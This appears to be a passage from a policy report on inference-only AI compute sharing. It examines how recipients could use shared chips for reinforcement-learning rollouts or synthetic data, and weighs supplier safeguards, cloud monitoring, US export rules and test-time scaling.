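A recipient could use the shared chips to help build a better model without running any weight updates on them. Much of the computation in modern AI development is inference, which developers can run on different machines from those used for training. This matters most for reinforcement learning, where the recipient could generate the rollouts (a model's attempts at tasks) on the shared chips and update the weights on its own chips.

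### One step of reinforcement learning

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how the American company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics and coding problems. Each step worked like this:

1. Machines running the current model, here called generators, wrote 16 attempts at each of 256 problems.
2. A grader scored the attempts by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running tests on a program.
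3. A trainer changed the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. The generators downloaded the new weights and began the next batch.

The trainer compares each attempt's score with the average for all attempts at the same problem. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so in the simplest version the right attempts count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the attempts provide no training signal.

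The generators run only forward passes, so their work is inference in the strict sense. For a larger model, *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) used standard inference servers with an added command for replacing the weights. A monitor would correctly label the work as inference, and a verifier who reran a sample of the jobs with the recorded weights would get the same answers.

### What passes between the machines

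Generators send text to the trainer and receive new weights, but they don't need to communicate with each other. Senghaas and colleagues generated 4,096 attempts per step on 44 machines with eight Nvidia H200s each. Each attempt could be up to about 65,000 tokens long, and a step took about 25 minutes. Even if every attempt had reached the maximum length, each machine would have sent only about 9 kilobytes of text per second. The interconnect prototype recorded a similar rate during ordinary text generation.

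The weights are much larger. Sending 62 gigabytes of weights to INTELLECT-2's generators, which belonged to volunteers in different parts of the world, took 14 minutes on average. Under the prototype's proposed cap of 1 MB/s, the same transfer would have taken 17 hours.

But the trainer doesn't have to send all the weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99 percent of the weights the generators use stay the same from one step to the next. Reinforcement learning usually changes weights by tiny amounts, and generators use weights rounded to 16 bits, so a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears in the rounding. The trainer keeps a more precise copy, in which small changes add up until they are large enough to change the rounded weight.

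In Miahi and Belilovsky's tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, sending only the visible changes cut the data more than a hundredfold, and the generators ended up with exactly the same weights. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) reports that fewer than 2 percent of weights changed between versions in tests that included a 30-billion-parameter model.

If the same saving had applied to INTELLECT-2, each update would have been about 0.6 gigabytes. Sending one would take ten minutes at 1 MB/s, while a step of the run took about 22 minutes. Under Scher and Thiergart's stricter cap of 0.125 MB/s, sending one would take more than 80 minutes, or almost four steps. Training can tolerate some delay because generators can keep working with older weights. INTELLECT-2 used attempts generated with weights two steps old, and Senghaas and colleagues allowed weights up to eight steps old.

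Companies already train this way. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trained a trillion-parameter model with generators in the United States and Europe. Each step's changes to the model compressed to a few gigabytes. The generators downloaded them from ordinary cloud storage and had no direct connection to the training cluster.

One safeguard suggested for interconnect limits is an occasional fast connection that carries data only into a pod. This safeguard is weaker against a generator, which receives large files and sends out only text. The supplier would therefore have to check which weights the pod received.

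### How much of the work is generation

Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so if the trainer used every token once, generation would account for a quarter of the arithmetic. Generation usually takes a larger share of chip time because decode uses the chips inefficiently and the trainer discards many attempts. At the H100 speeds in the earlier examples, decode takes eight times as long per operation as training, which alone raises generation's share of chip time to 73 percent. Senghaas and colleagues also assigned 73 percent of their machines (44 of 60) to generation, although such a close match is partly luck.

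The share of running time spent generating answers grows with their length. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured it at 84 to 91 percent when answers could reach 16,000 tokens, and over 95 percent at 32,000 or more. The share is smaller when a model spends time using tools. In *RollArt* (2025), Gao, Zhao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fix software. Generation took 54 percent of the time, training took 23 percent, and much of the rest went to starting the test environments. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites earlier measurements of about 70 percent to over 90 percent but found 49 to 58 percent in its own tests.

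| Source | What it measured | Share for generation |
|---|---|---|
| Jaghouar and colleagues | FLOP, 32-billion-parameter model | 80–82% |
| Senghaas and colleagues | Machines, 106-billion-parameter model | 73% |
| *History Rhymes* | Time, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 84–91% |
| Gao and colleagues | Time, software agent | 54% |
| *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* | Time, its own tests | 49–58% |

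The measures differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, generation takes about half of the work or more in all of them.

### A recipient with a small training cluster

Suppose generation takes 80 percent of the compute and the recipient owns 1,000 H100s. Working alone, the recipient would use 800 of them to generate attempts and 200 to update the weights. If 4,000 shared H100s generated the attempts instead, all 1,000 of its own chips could update the weights, and it could do a run five times as large in the same time. Over 30 days, its own chips would do about 10²⁴ FLOP of updates instead of 2 × 10²³.

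More generally, if generation takes a fraction g of the compute, the run can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − g). The recipient then needs g/(1 − g) shared chips for each chip of its own.

| Share for generation | Size of run compared with working alone | Shared chips per chip owned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1 |
| 70% | 3.3 times | 2.3 |
| 80% | 5 times | 4 |
| 90% | 10 times | 9 |
| 95% | 20 times | 19 |

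The 4,000 shared chips in this example are only an eighth of the 32,000 that served a large population earlier. The recipient would also need enough good problems and enough machines to grade the answers, so the real gain could be smaller.

The gain would also be much smaller for a recipient without an existing model, because it would first have to do pre-training, the large initial training run on ordinary text. Post-training took about 20 percent of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, by the estimate cited earlier. If generation were 80 percent of that, the recipient could move only 16 percent of the total to the shared chips, and its whole project could be only about 1.2 times as large as without them.

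A recipient can avoid pre-training by starting from an open model. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, and Senghaas and colleagues started from GLM-4.5-Air's base model. Both models came from Chinese companies. Shared inference chips are therefore much more useful to a recipient for improving an available model than for pre-training a new one.

The improvement varies a lot. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8 on a mathematics competition, compared with 76.6 for its starting model. The gain was small partly because the starting model had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's coding test, compared with 36.0 for its starting model, Kimi K2.5, although some of that gain came from further pre-training. On a public test covering several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's setup and 73.0 in the Kimi developer's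 setup.

### Synthetic data and smaller models

Synthetic data is simpler to produce than reinforcement learning rollouts because the model generating it never needs new weights. In distillation, a large "teacher" model usually generates the text used to train a smaller "student" model.

For INTELLECT-3, writing the training text would take about as much compute as training on it once. Before reinforcement learning, Senghaas and colleagues trained the model on about 217 billion tokens, mostly worked solutions written by a version of DeepSeek-R1. That version uses about 37 billion parameters on each token, so writing the text would take 2 × 37 billion × 217 billion, or about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. INTELLECT-3 uses 12 billion parameters on each token, so training on the text once would take 6 × 12 billion × 217 billion, which is also about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP.

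Generating the text and training the student take almost the same amount of arithmetic, but decode is so much slower that generation would take about 89 percent of the chip time. At the same speeds as before, the 32,000 shared H100s could generate all the text in under three hours, and a recipient with 512 H100s of its own could train the student in less than a day. The estimate assumes that the teacher wrote every token and none were discarded.

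| Teacher and student (parameters used per token) | Generation's share of arithmetic | Generation's share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, 70 billion | 25% | 73% |
| 37 billion, 12 billion | 51% | 89% |
| 70 billion, 8 billion | 74% | 96% |
| 70 billion, 70 billion, keeping one answer in four | 57% | 91% |

Shared chips therefore save the recipient the most work when the student model is small or when the recipient keeps only the best answers. They save much less of the work that limits a large pre-training run. The national service in the earlier example could generate 15 trillion tokens in 15 days, but a recipient with 512 H100s of its own would need almost a year to train the 70-billion-parameter model on those tokens.

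Generating the data doesn't require one large data center either. In July 2025 Prime Intellect released SYNTHETIC-2, a set of four million reasoning traces generated collaboratively. Senghaas and colleagues later drew heavily on it for INTELLECT-3's coding problems.

### Were H20s development chips?

This question was central to the debate over Nvidia's H20. When IFP urged the US government to block H20 shipments, it pointed out that developers had begun using inference chips to generate synthetic data and do reinforcement learning.

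In *Ban the H20*, Somala described a cycle in which a reasoning model writes data that improves the next base model, which then becomes a better reasoning model. He also pointed out that much of China's computing power was scattered among small clusters, which made it poorly suited to frontier training but still useful for inference.

Later work by Chinese researchers supports the claim that H20s help with development. *StreamRL* (2025) generated attempts on 32 H20s in the cloud and trained in a separate cluster of H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. For the same hardware cost, it produced 23 to 31 percent more than a system that did both in one data center. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) calculated in *AReaL-Hex* that the H20 was 2.72 times as cost-efficient as the H800 at generating attempts.

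The same measurements support the opposing argument, that weight updates still need training hardware. Yan and colleagues found the H800 3.12 times as cost-efficient as the H20 for updates. Five H20s could not match one H800, although their combined arithmetic speed should have been about equal on paper. For a fixed rental budget, a mix of both chips worked best, finishing at least 1.49 times as fast as either chip alone.

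Pre-training also still needs large amounts of compute. In *Silent Saboteurs*, Rhodium Group expected developers to use DeepSeek's efficiency techniques to build bigger models instead of cutting their compute budgets, although some people had concluded from DeepSeek's models that large clusters no longer mattered. Even so, Rhodium thought the United States would probably extend its controls to chips like the H20.

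Both sides are partly right, because an H20 is most valuable to a recipient that also has training chips. A rival with several thousand training chips could generate rollouts on H20s and free most of its training chips for model updates. A poor country with no training cluster could do little with extra rollouts.

The H20's weak arithmetic doesn't rule out updates entirely either. *When Shards Fly* (2026) reports reinforcement-learning experiments on machines with the H20-3e, a version with more memory. Weak arithmetic also limits some kinds of generation. Gao and colleagues compared H20s with H800s at equal hardware cost. On a mathematics task with long answers, the H20s took 49 to 79 percent as long as the H800s. On a game with many turns, the H800s took as little as 53 percent as long as the H20s, because the model had to keep rereading a growing history. A supplier that limits arithmetic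 would therefore slow training more for some agents than for models that write long answers to a single problem.

### What the supplier could do about it

The supplier could count generated tokens, restrict changes to the weights, approve models or inspect the outputs.

| Remedy | Effect on reinforcement learning | Effect on synthetic data | Main cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token limits | Weak in a large service | Weak in a large service | Heavy users run out |
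| Rare weight replacement | Strong against frequent updates | None | Slower upgrades and fixes |
| Approved models only | Strong if checks are exact | Little | Less choice and slower local adaptation |
| Output inspection | Catches careless users | Catches careless users | Loss of privacy and false accusations |

**Counting tokens** takes few resources and doesn't require anyone to read them. Caputo suggests that regulators monitor inference compute and data as well as training. But INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning used at most about 15 billion tokens a day, or 1.5 percent of the trillion the national service generates. Demand could easily vary by that much from day to day.

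A limit for each person would be tighter, but a government could create false users, and the limit would restrict honest programmers most. Someone whose coding agent works all day may need many times the 20,000 tokens allowed for an average person. The per-person figure is more useful for deciding how many chips to supply, because a recipient with little spare capacity would have to reduce service to its own citizens to generate rollouts for training.

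**Blocking frequent weight replacement** would do much more against reinforcement learning. Senghaas and colleagues discarded attempts generated with weights more than eight versions old, which is a little over three hours at their pace. A limit of one replacement a week would make that method unworkable. The limit would also have to cover adapters. It would have to cover partial changes too, because the trainer needs to send only about 1 percent of the weights each time.

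Most people would hardly notice a weekly limit, since services don't normally replace their models every few minutes. Operators would lose some flexibility to test new models or switch between specialized ones during the day. Urgent security fixes would need an exception approved by inspectors.

The recipient could respond by working in larger rounds. It could generate attempts for a week with one version of the model, train on the best of them elsewhere and load the result the following week. This would probably be less efficient than updating every half hour, but it would still allow 52 rounds a year. A chip with a fixed model would prevent this, provided that the recipient couldn't keep loading new adapters, but the recipient could still use the chip to generate synthetic data.

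**Allowing only approved models** would close the weekly route if inspectors refused to approve the recipient's improved versions. INTELLECT-2 included a check that might help enforce this rule. Its trainer relied on generators belonging to strangers, so each generator recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations every 32 tokens. A validator could recompute the fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the generator had written the answer, because it could process the finished text in parallel. Recording the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1 percent.

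A supplier could use the same method to look for unapproved weights. Jaghouar and colleagues report that it reliably detects altered or more heavily rounded models. Telling one training step from the next would be harder, because the weights barely change between steps and the check has to allow for small differences between chips. Exact re-execution, where available, would avoid this problem.

The approval requirement would burden people who need local versions of a model. A hospital that fine-tuned one on the recipient's small, separate training cluster would have to wait for approval before using it on the shared chips. The supplier would also have to decide whether an improved model was a harmless local adaptation or a step towards a stronger general one. Approval wouldn't stop distillation, because the recipient could use an approved model as the teacher.

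**Inspecting outputs** could reveal obvious signs of training use, such as 16 attempts at each of hundreds of mathematics problems. But software may also send a model the same question several times and take the most common answer, and companies run large sets of test questions to compare models. A recipient could also hide the pattern by rewording the problems and spreading them across pods and days.

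Coding work would be especially hard to classify. Cursor deliberately trains with tools like those its customers use and runs a copy of its commercial system for the rollouts. In both training and customer use, an agent reads a bug report, edits files and runs tests. An inspector who saw only the conversation might be unable to tell a customer's repair from a training exercise, and the company could keep a real repair and train on it later.

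Inspectors looking for such patterns would need access to private code, medical questions and government documents. Automated filters could reduce how much inspectors read, but would still lead to false accusations against programmers and researchers. The supplier would learn more by checking the recipient's known training clusters, because outputs can change a model's weights only after they reach a training cluster. Those checks wouldn't reveal training on chips the recipient had hidden.

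## Is it safer to host the model than to hand over the compute?

Most of the safeguards described so far try to restrain someone who has the chips and chooses what to run on them. A supplier can avoid this problem by running the model itself and selling access to its answers. Users can then send prompts but can't load a training program. Hosting is therefore the safest form of delivery for the supplier, but it also gives the recipient the least control.

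### Four forms of delivery

The supplier has two options between hosting a model and selling chips outright. It can rent out machines in its own territory and let customers choose which programs to run, which cloud companies call infrastructure as a service. It can also install machines in the recipient's territory and operate them itself.

| | Hosted model service | Rented machines in the supplier's territory | Supplier-run machines in the recipient's territory | Chips the recipient owns |
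|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | Supplier | Recipient, on the supplier's machines | Supplier, but on the recipient's soil | Recipient |
| Who chooses the programs | Supplier | Recipient | Supplier, unless it rents the machines out | Recipient |
| What the supplier can see | Prompts, answers and each account's use, unless encryption hides them | Customer's identity, capacity, power and network traffic | The same as for hosting or renting | Only what chips or inspectors report |
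| How fast it can withdraw access | Minutes | Minutes | Minutes, unless the recipient seizes the machines | It can stop only future deliveries, unless the chips need licences |
| What training remains possible | Only fine-tuning that the supplier offers | Anything that fits on the rented chips, until the supplier stops it | None if the supplier only serves models | Anything the chips' built-in limits allow |

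Who controls the programs matters more than where the machines are. A recipient that rents 32,000 H100s in the supplier's own territory could finish the training run in the earlier example in under six days. If the supplier used the same chips to serve a model from a building in the recipient's capital, the recipient couldn't train on them without first taking control of them. But the recipient's government might be able to get the supplier's weights, so a supplier with a secret model might prefer to host it in its own territory.

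Renting still gives the supplier more control than selling. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) advised BIS, the US export-control agency, against a blanket ban on renting controlled chips to Chinese customers. They pointed out that a government cannot monitor or change how ordinary chips are used after export, while a cloud provider can measure each customer's use and cut it off at any time. They also expected that a ban would push China to build its own capabilities and would drive customers to countries with looser rules.

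None of the four forms stops a recipient from moving its inference to the supplier's machines and using its own chips for training, which Heim and Egan mention as something to watch for. If a country was using 32,000 H100s to serve its population and a hosted service took over that work, all 32,000 would be free for training. Even a perfectly controlled service therefore adds to the training capacity of a rival with many chips, though not to that of a country with none.

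### What a cloud provider can see

Cloud providers normally promise not to read their customers' code and data, so a supplier that rents out machines needs to detect training without reading them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used providers' privacy policies and six interviews with large and small companies to examine what providers know without that access, in *Governing Through the Cloud*.

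| Information | Do providers already collect it? | What it reveals | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer claims to be | Give false details |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computation the customer could have done | Very difficult |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Signs of training or inference | Change the program, probably at a cost in speed |
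| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | More detailed signs of the same kind | Change the program, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Exactly what the customer ran | – |

Billing records alone give an upper limit on how much training a customer could have done. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the hours of use, then adjusts for how efficiently programs normally use the chips. Heim and colleagues call this "compute accounting" and think it is feasible with existing data. It works well for ruling out small customers but can't clear a large inference customer, because 32,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in about 90 days.

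The provider has to classify customers' work to tell large inference customers from large training customers. Heim and colleagues judged this "likely feasible" for large pre-training and inference jobs. They cite a classifier that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs on a university cluster. But they warn that the researchers ran most of those jobs themselves and that real customers vary more. They add that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent company to a regulator. They suggest asking customers to declare their work, checking the declarations automatically, and following up on doubtful cases.

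The 2026 detector tests described earlier support both their optimism about detecting ordinary training and their concern about disguised training. Unlike the verifiers in those tests, cloud providers own the power meters and network switches, so a customer can't replace the readings with a recording of genuine inference, but the customer can still disguise the training program itself.

Since 2024, governments have relied more on customers' identity and computing capacity than on classifying their work as training or inference. Biden's order required cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The American rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 depends mainly on who owns the customer and how much computing power that customer can use. Its limit applies to both training and inference, with an exemption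 for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

### False customers and divided work

Identity checks are only useful if the provider can find out who is behind a company. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers copy banks, which investigate the real owners of high-risk customers and sometimes commission intelligence reports on them. This would be practical because few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

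The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, shows how slow such checks can be. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the company rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, and that American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and sent agents to inspect the company's sites with Singapore's police. The investigation was still open in November 2026. A supplier that sells chips to an intermediary also depends on that intermediary to identify the people using them.

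A customer can also give its real name and divide the work among several providers. Using them all at once requires low-communication training, but using them one after another is easy. The customer trains for a month with one provider, saves the model and continues with another. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the full-precision weights and optimizer state take up about 840 gigabytes and would copy in 11 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. A service that generates a trillion tokens a day sends out about two terabytes of text daily, even in compact form, so a transfer of this size wouldn't necessarily stand out.

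If a customer split a training run across several providers, each would see only part of it. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer can compute as well as how much computation it uses in total. A customer with 32,000 chips for three weeks would stay under a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, but the provider could tell from its rate of computing that it could cross the threshold by continuing the run elsewhere. Heim and Egan suggest that providers compare lists of customers near the threshold using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names that appear on more than one list. For an inference-only agreement, the simplest remedy is to require the recipient to rent from a few approved providers that report to the same verifier. This wouldn't catch recipients who rent elsewhere under other names.

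### Fine-tuning as a service

Hosting offers another way to let hospitals and local developers adapt models under a ban on changing weights. Several AI companies already fine-tune models on examples that customers upload. The company keeps the new weights, and the customer gets access to the adapted model.

Suppose a hospital has 50 million tokens of medical text. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on it once takes 6 × 70 billion × 50 million, or 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in about an hour. The supplier would know exactly how much compute the training used. It would also have a record of every earlier change to the model, so a customer couldn't hide a long training run by splitting it into many small ones. An agreement with a strict weight ban would need an exception for training done by the supplier.

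The hospital would have to let the supplier's machines process its patients' records, which privacy law may forbid. The supplier would also decide which adaptations to allow, and the hospital couldn't take its adapted model to a competitor. So some recipients may still prefer the small, monitored training cluster described earlier. Fine-tuning as a service better suits recipients that have too few engineers to run such a cluster, or whose data isn't sensitive.

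### How governments allocate compute now

The United States has tried several ways of deciding who gets advanced chips, but none reserves the chips for inference. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, published in January 2025, would have allocated them by country. Close allies could have imported chips almost freely, countries under American arms embargoes could have imported hardly any, and most others would have had a quota of about 50,000 H100s over three years, which companies with special authorization could have exceeded. A country that used its whole quota could have completed the example training run in under four days, so the quota would have limited the size of a country's AI projects without preventing it from training models.

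BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, which would have affected suppliers that wanted to host those models abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework, and BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the withdrawal removed the control on weights and a separate authorization for approved data centers.

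The Trump administration has put more emphasis on selling complete systems. A July 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers. The program is meant to spread American technology, and a package could use any of the four forms of delivery. The government could use the program to make an inference-only offer.

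The largest Gulf project resembles the third form. Stargate UAE, announced in May 2025, is a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and for Humain, a Saudi company. That is more chips than in the national AI service example, and each is considerably faster than an H100. Having American operators gives the US government some control over how the Stargate machines are used, but the agreement doesn't limit the machines to inference.

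### The 2026 rule on remote access

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips that they couldn't legally buy. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service and fell outside its export rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how operators built data centers in Southeast Asia to meet this demand.

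BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements.

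"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the combined score of about 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the earlier example, that many chips could serve about 1.2 million people. They could also pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about 38 days. A substantial training run could therefore stay under the threshold, while any large inference service would need a license.

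The limit applies to a single data center or to several that share work as one unit, so a Chinese company might rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators and stay below the limit at every site. If the company trained one model across all ten sites, BIS could argue that they had become linked, but it would first have to discover the training.

Operators also have to keep checking who uses the chips after they arrive. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that access through an intermediary counts, and that a data center needs authorization if it later starts serving restricted customers above the limit. BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data center's customer checks and to treat missing information as a warning sign. An inference-only agreement could impose a similar duty, requiring permission for any change from inference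 to training.

BIS's January 2026 rule in the Federal Register leaves the buyer to screen remote users of chips inside China, such as the H200s discussed earlier. An inference-only agreement that did the same would rely on the recipient to report its own violations.

It is less certain how long the November rule will last in its present form. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it as of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). BIS now says that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

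### What recipients fear and what suppliers can promise

These changes give recipients good reason to worry about being cut off. Within two years, the United States published a quota system, abandoned it and imposed new license requirements on five countries. Data centers already serving restricted customers above the limit got 90 days to obtain a license or face future export restrictions. Further changes are possible. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a push in Congress for stricter chip controls in the year-end defense bill. A country that closed its own data centers and relied on a hosted service would be exposed to every such change.

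Using several suppliers gives a recipient limited protection if they all depend on chips covered by the November rule, which applies anywhere in the world, even to chips inside foreign-made equipment. A recipient could buy one service from a company in Europe and another from a company in Asia, and a single decision in Washington could stop both from getting more chips. To be independent, the suppliers would need different sources of chips as well as different owners. They should also be able to run the same model, which is easiest if its weights are public. Public weights also help keep the price down, because any operator can offer the model and compete for customers. If only one company can provide a model, the recipient needs a long contract with a fixed price.

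For **confidentiality**, the supplier can use the confidential computing described earlier. The recipient couldn't use it to hide training in a hosted service, because the supplier chooses the program. The recipient can check that the program is an approved one that doesn't store prompts. A health ministry could then use the service without showing its doctors' questions to the supplier's staff. But the supplier could no longer check those conversations for misuse, including signs that someone was collecting the answers as training data.

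An **internationally run facility** could protect recipients from pressure by any one government. The International Atomic Energy Agency has had a similar arrangement for nuclear fuel since 2019, keeping a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states whose normal supply fails. Computing power is harder to hold in reserve, because chips lose value while they sit idle. Countries could share the cost if they didn't expect to be cut off at the same time. For example, ten countries that each needed 4,000 chips could share 4,000 spares, adding a tenth to their costs. If the facility used American chips, it would still need a promise from the US government not to block replacements.

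As a cheaper reserve, the recipient could keep a stock of fixed-model chips, such as Taalas's HC1, in its own territory. Their small model would be much less capable than a frontier service, but it might keep a tax office running.

The supplier could also promise **notice** before ending the service, and this promise is much safer if the supplier hosts the model. With 90 days' notice, a recipient renting 32,000 H100s could complete the example training run about 15 times, unless the supplier was ready to cut it off for starting. If the supplier used the same chips to host the model, the recipient could only ask questions and collect the answers during those 90 days. A supplier that insists on hosting can therefore safely offer a year's notice or more, and should do so if it wants governments to depend on the service.

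## Does inference-only sharing preserve a capability gap?

A recipient that never changes a model's weights can still improve its results by using more compute on each task, which researchers call test-time scaling. This matters most to a supplier that shares inference with a rival and wants to stay ahead. The supplier can be ahead because it can run a better model (the model gap), complete harder tasks if spending is unlimited (the task gap), or do more work at once (the work gap).

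These gaps can change separately. Suppose the supplier's model finds a certain kind of software flaw in half of its attempts, and the recipient's older model finds it in one out of a hundred. The model gap is large, but after several hundred attempts the recipient will probably find the flaw too, which closes the task gap for that flaw. If the recipient has enough chips to examine thousands of programs this way, it may also close the work gap.

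### Ways to spend more compute on a task

The simplest way to improve a model's answers with more inference compute is to let it reason for longer. The model writes out intermediate steps before answering, so it can break up the problem and correct its mistakes. OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to do this, in late 2024. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that on some science and mathematics tests, a model without this ability would need ten times as much training compute to do as well.

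A user can also run many separate attempts and keep one that passes a check, such as a program that passes its tests. Search applies the same idea to partial solutions by comparing possible next steps and using more compute on the promising ones, as AlphaGo Zero did when it played Go. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Toby Ord, 2025) gives the system's final rating as 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, on a scale where the best human players score in the low 3,000s.

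Several copies of a model can also work as a team, some doing parts of the task and others checking the results. Somala describes automated researchers that improve their ideas through debate and automated evaluation. Teams and separate attempts can run on many chips at once, while a single chain of reasoning takes longer as it grows.

### When more attempts help

The formula for random checks of records also works for repeated attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is:

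1 − (1 − p)^k

The table shows the chance of ending with a right answer when a single attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time on average. In the middle column, the model always fails on half of the tasks and succeeds on 2 percent of attempts at each of the others. In the last column, the user stops at the first answer that passes a check, but the check also passes 5 percent of wrong answers.

| Attempts | Independent attempts, perfect check | Half of the tasks impossible | Check passes 5% of wrong answers |
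|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 17% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% | 17% |

Attempts aren't independent when they fail for the same reason. A model that lacks a necessary fact will probably make the same mistake every time. Without a reliable check, the user may have a right answer among a thousand and no way to identify it. Taking the most common answer doesn't help if the model usually gets the task wrong in the same way.

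Real tests contain tasks of varying difficulty, so success tends to rise more gradually than the formula predicts for a single task. *Scaling Laws* describes experiments by Brown and colleagues in which the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the number of attempts grew by a fixed factor. A mathematical analysis, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), concludes that extra inference is a better use of compute than extra training when the user can score answers well and the task is easy enough.

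### How much training can inference replace?

The best-known estimates predate reasoning models. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) studied five techniques, including search and repeated attempts, and estimated how much more inference compute a developer would need to match a model trained with more compute.

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Reduction in training compute |
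|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks with steps of reasoning or easier subtasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many cheap attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The largest savings appeared only in coding problems and formal mathematical proofs. In the board game Hex, the tradeoff between training and search disappeared as the system approached perfect play.

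Later work relies heavily on these estimates. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an example in which up to 100 times more inference is worth ten times more effective compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) uses the 2023 figures to warn that developers could stay under a training limit by shifting compute to inference. Ord also uses them, and estimates that ten times more inference is worth three to ten times more pre-training. Because these works share a source, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

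Ruiloba Portilla checked the rate against newer test results. To score 70 percent on a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts give a factor of about 14. The difference in FLOP may be smaller still, since models trained with less compute are often smaller and need less arithmetic per token. The training compute figures for many closed models are also only estimates.

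The exchange rate between training and inference compute varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI used about nine times as much compute to train gpt-oss-120b as its smaller companion, gpt-oss-20b. On a scientific coding test, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. On a test of using tools to serve customers, the smaller model gained more. These comparisons use only two settings for each model, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but they show why an agreement couldn't use the same rate for every task.

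### What larger budgets achieved in 2026

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have since tested much larger budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), they gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times as many as these tests usually allow. When the text grew too long for a model to keep track of, software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The models could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs they learned whether each answer was right.

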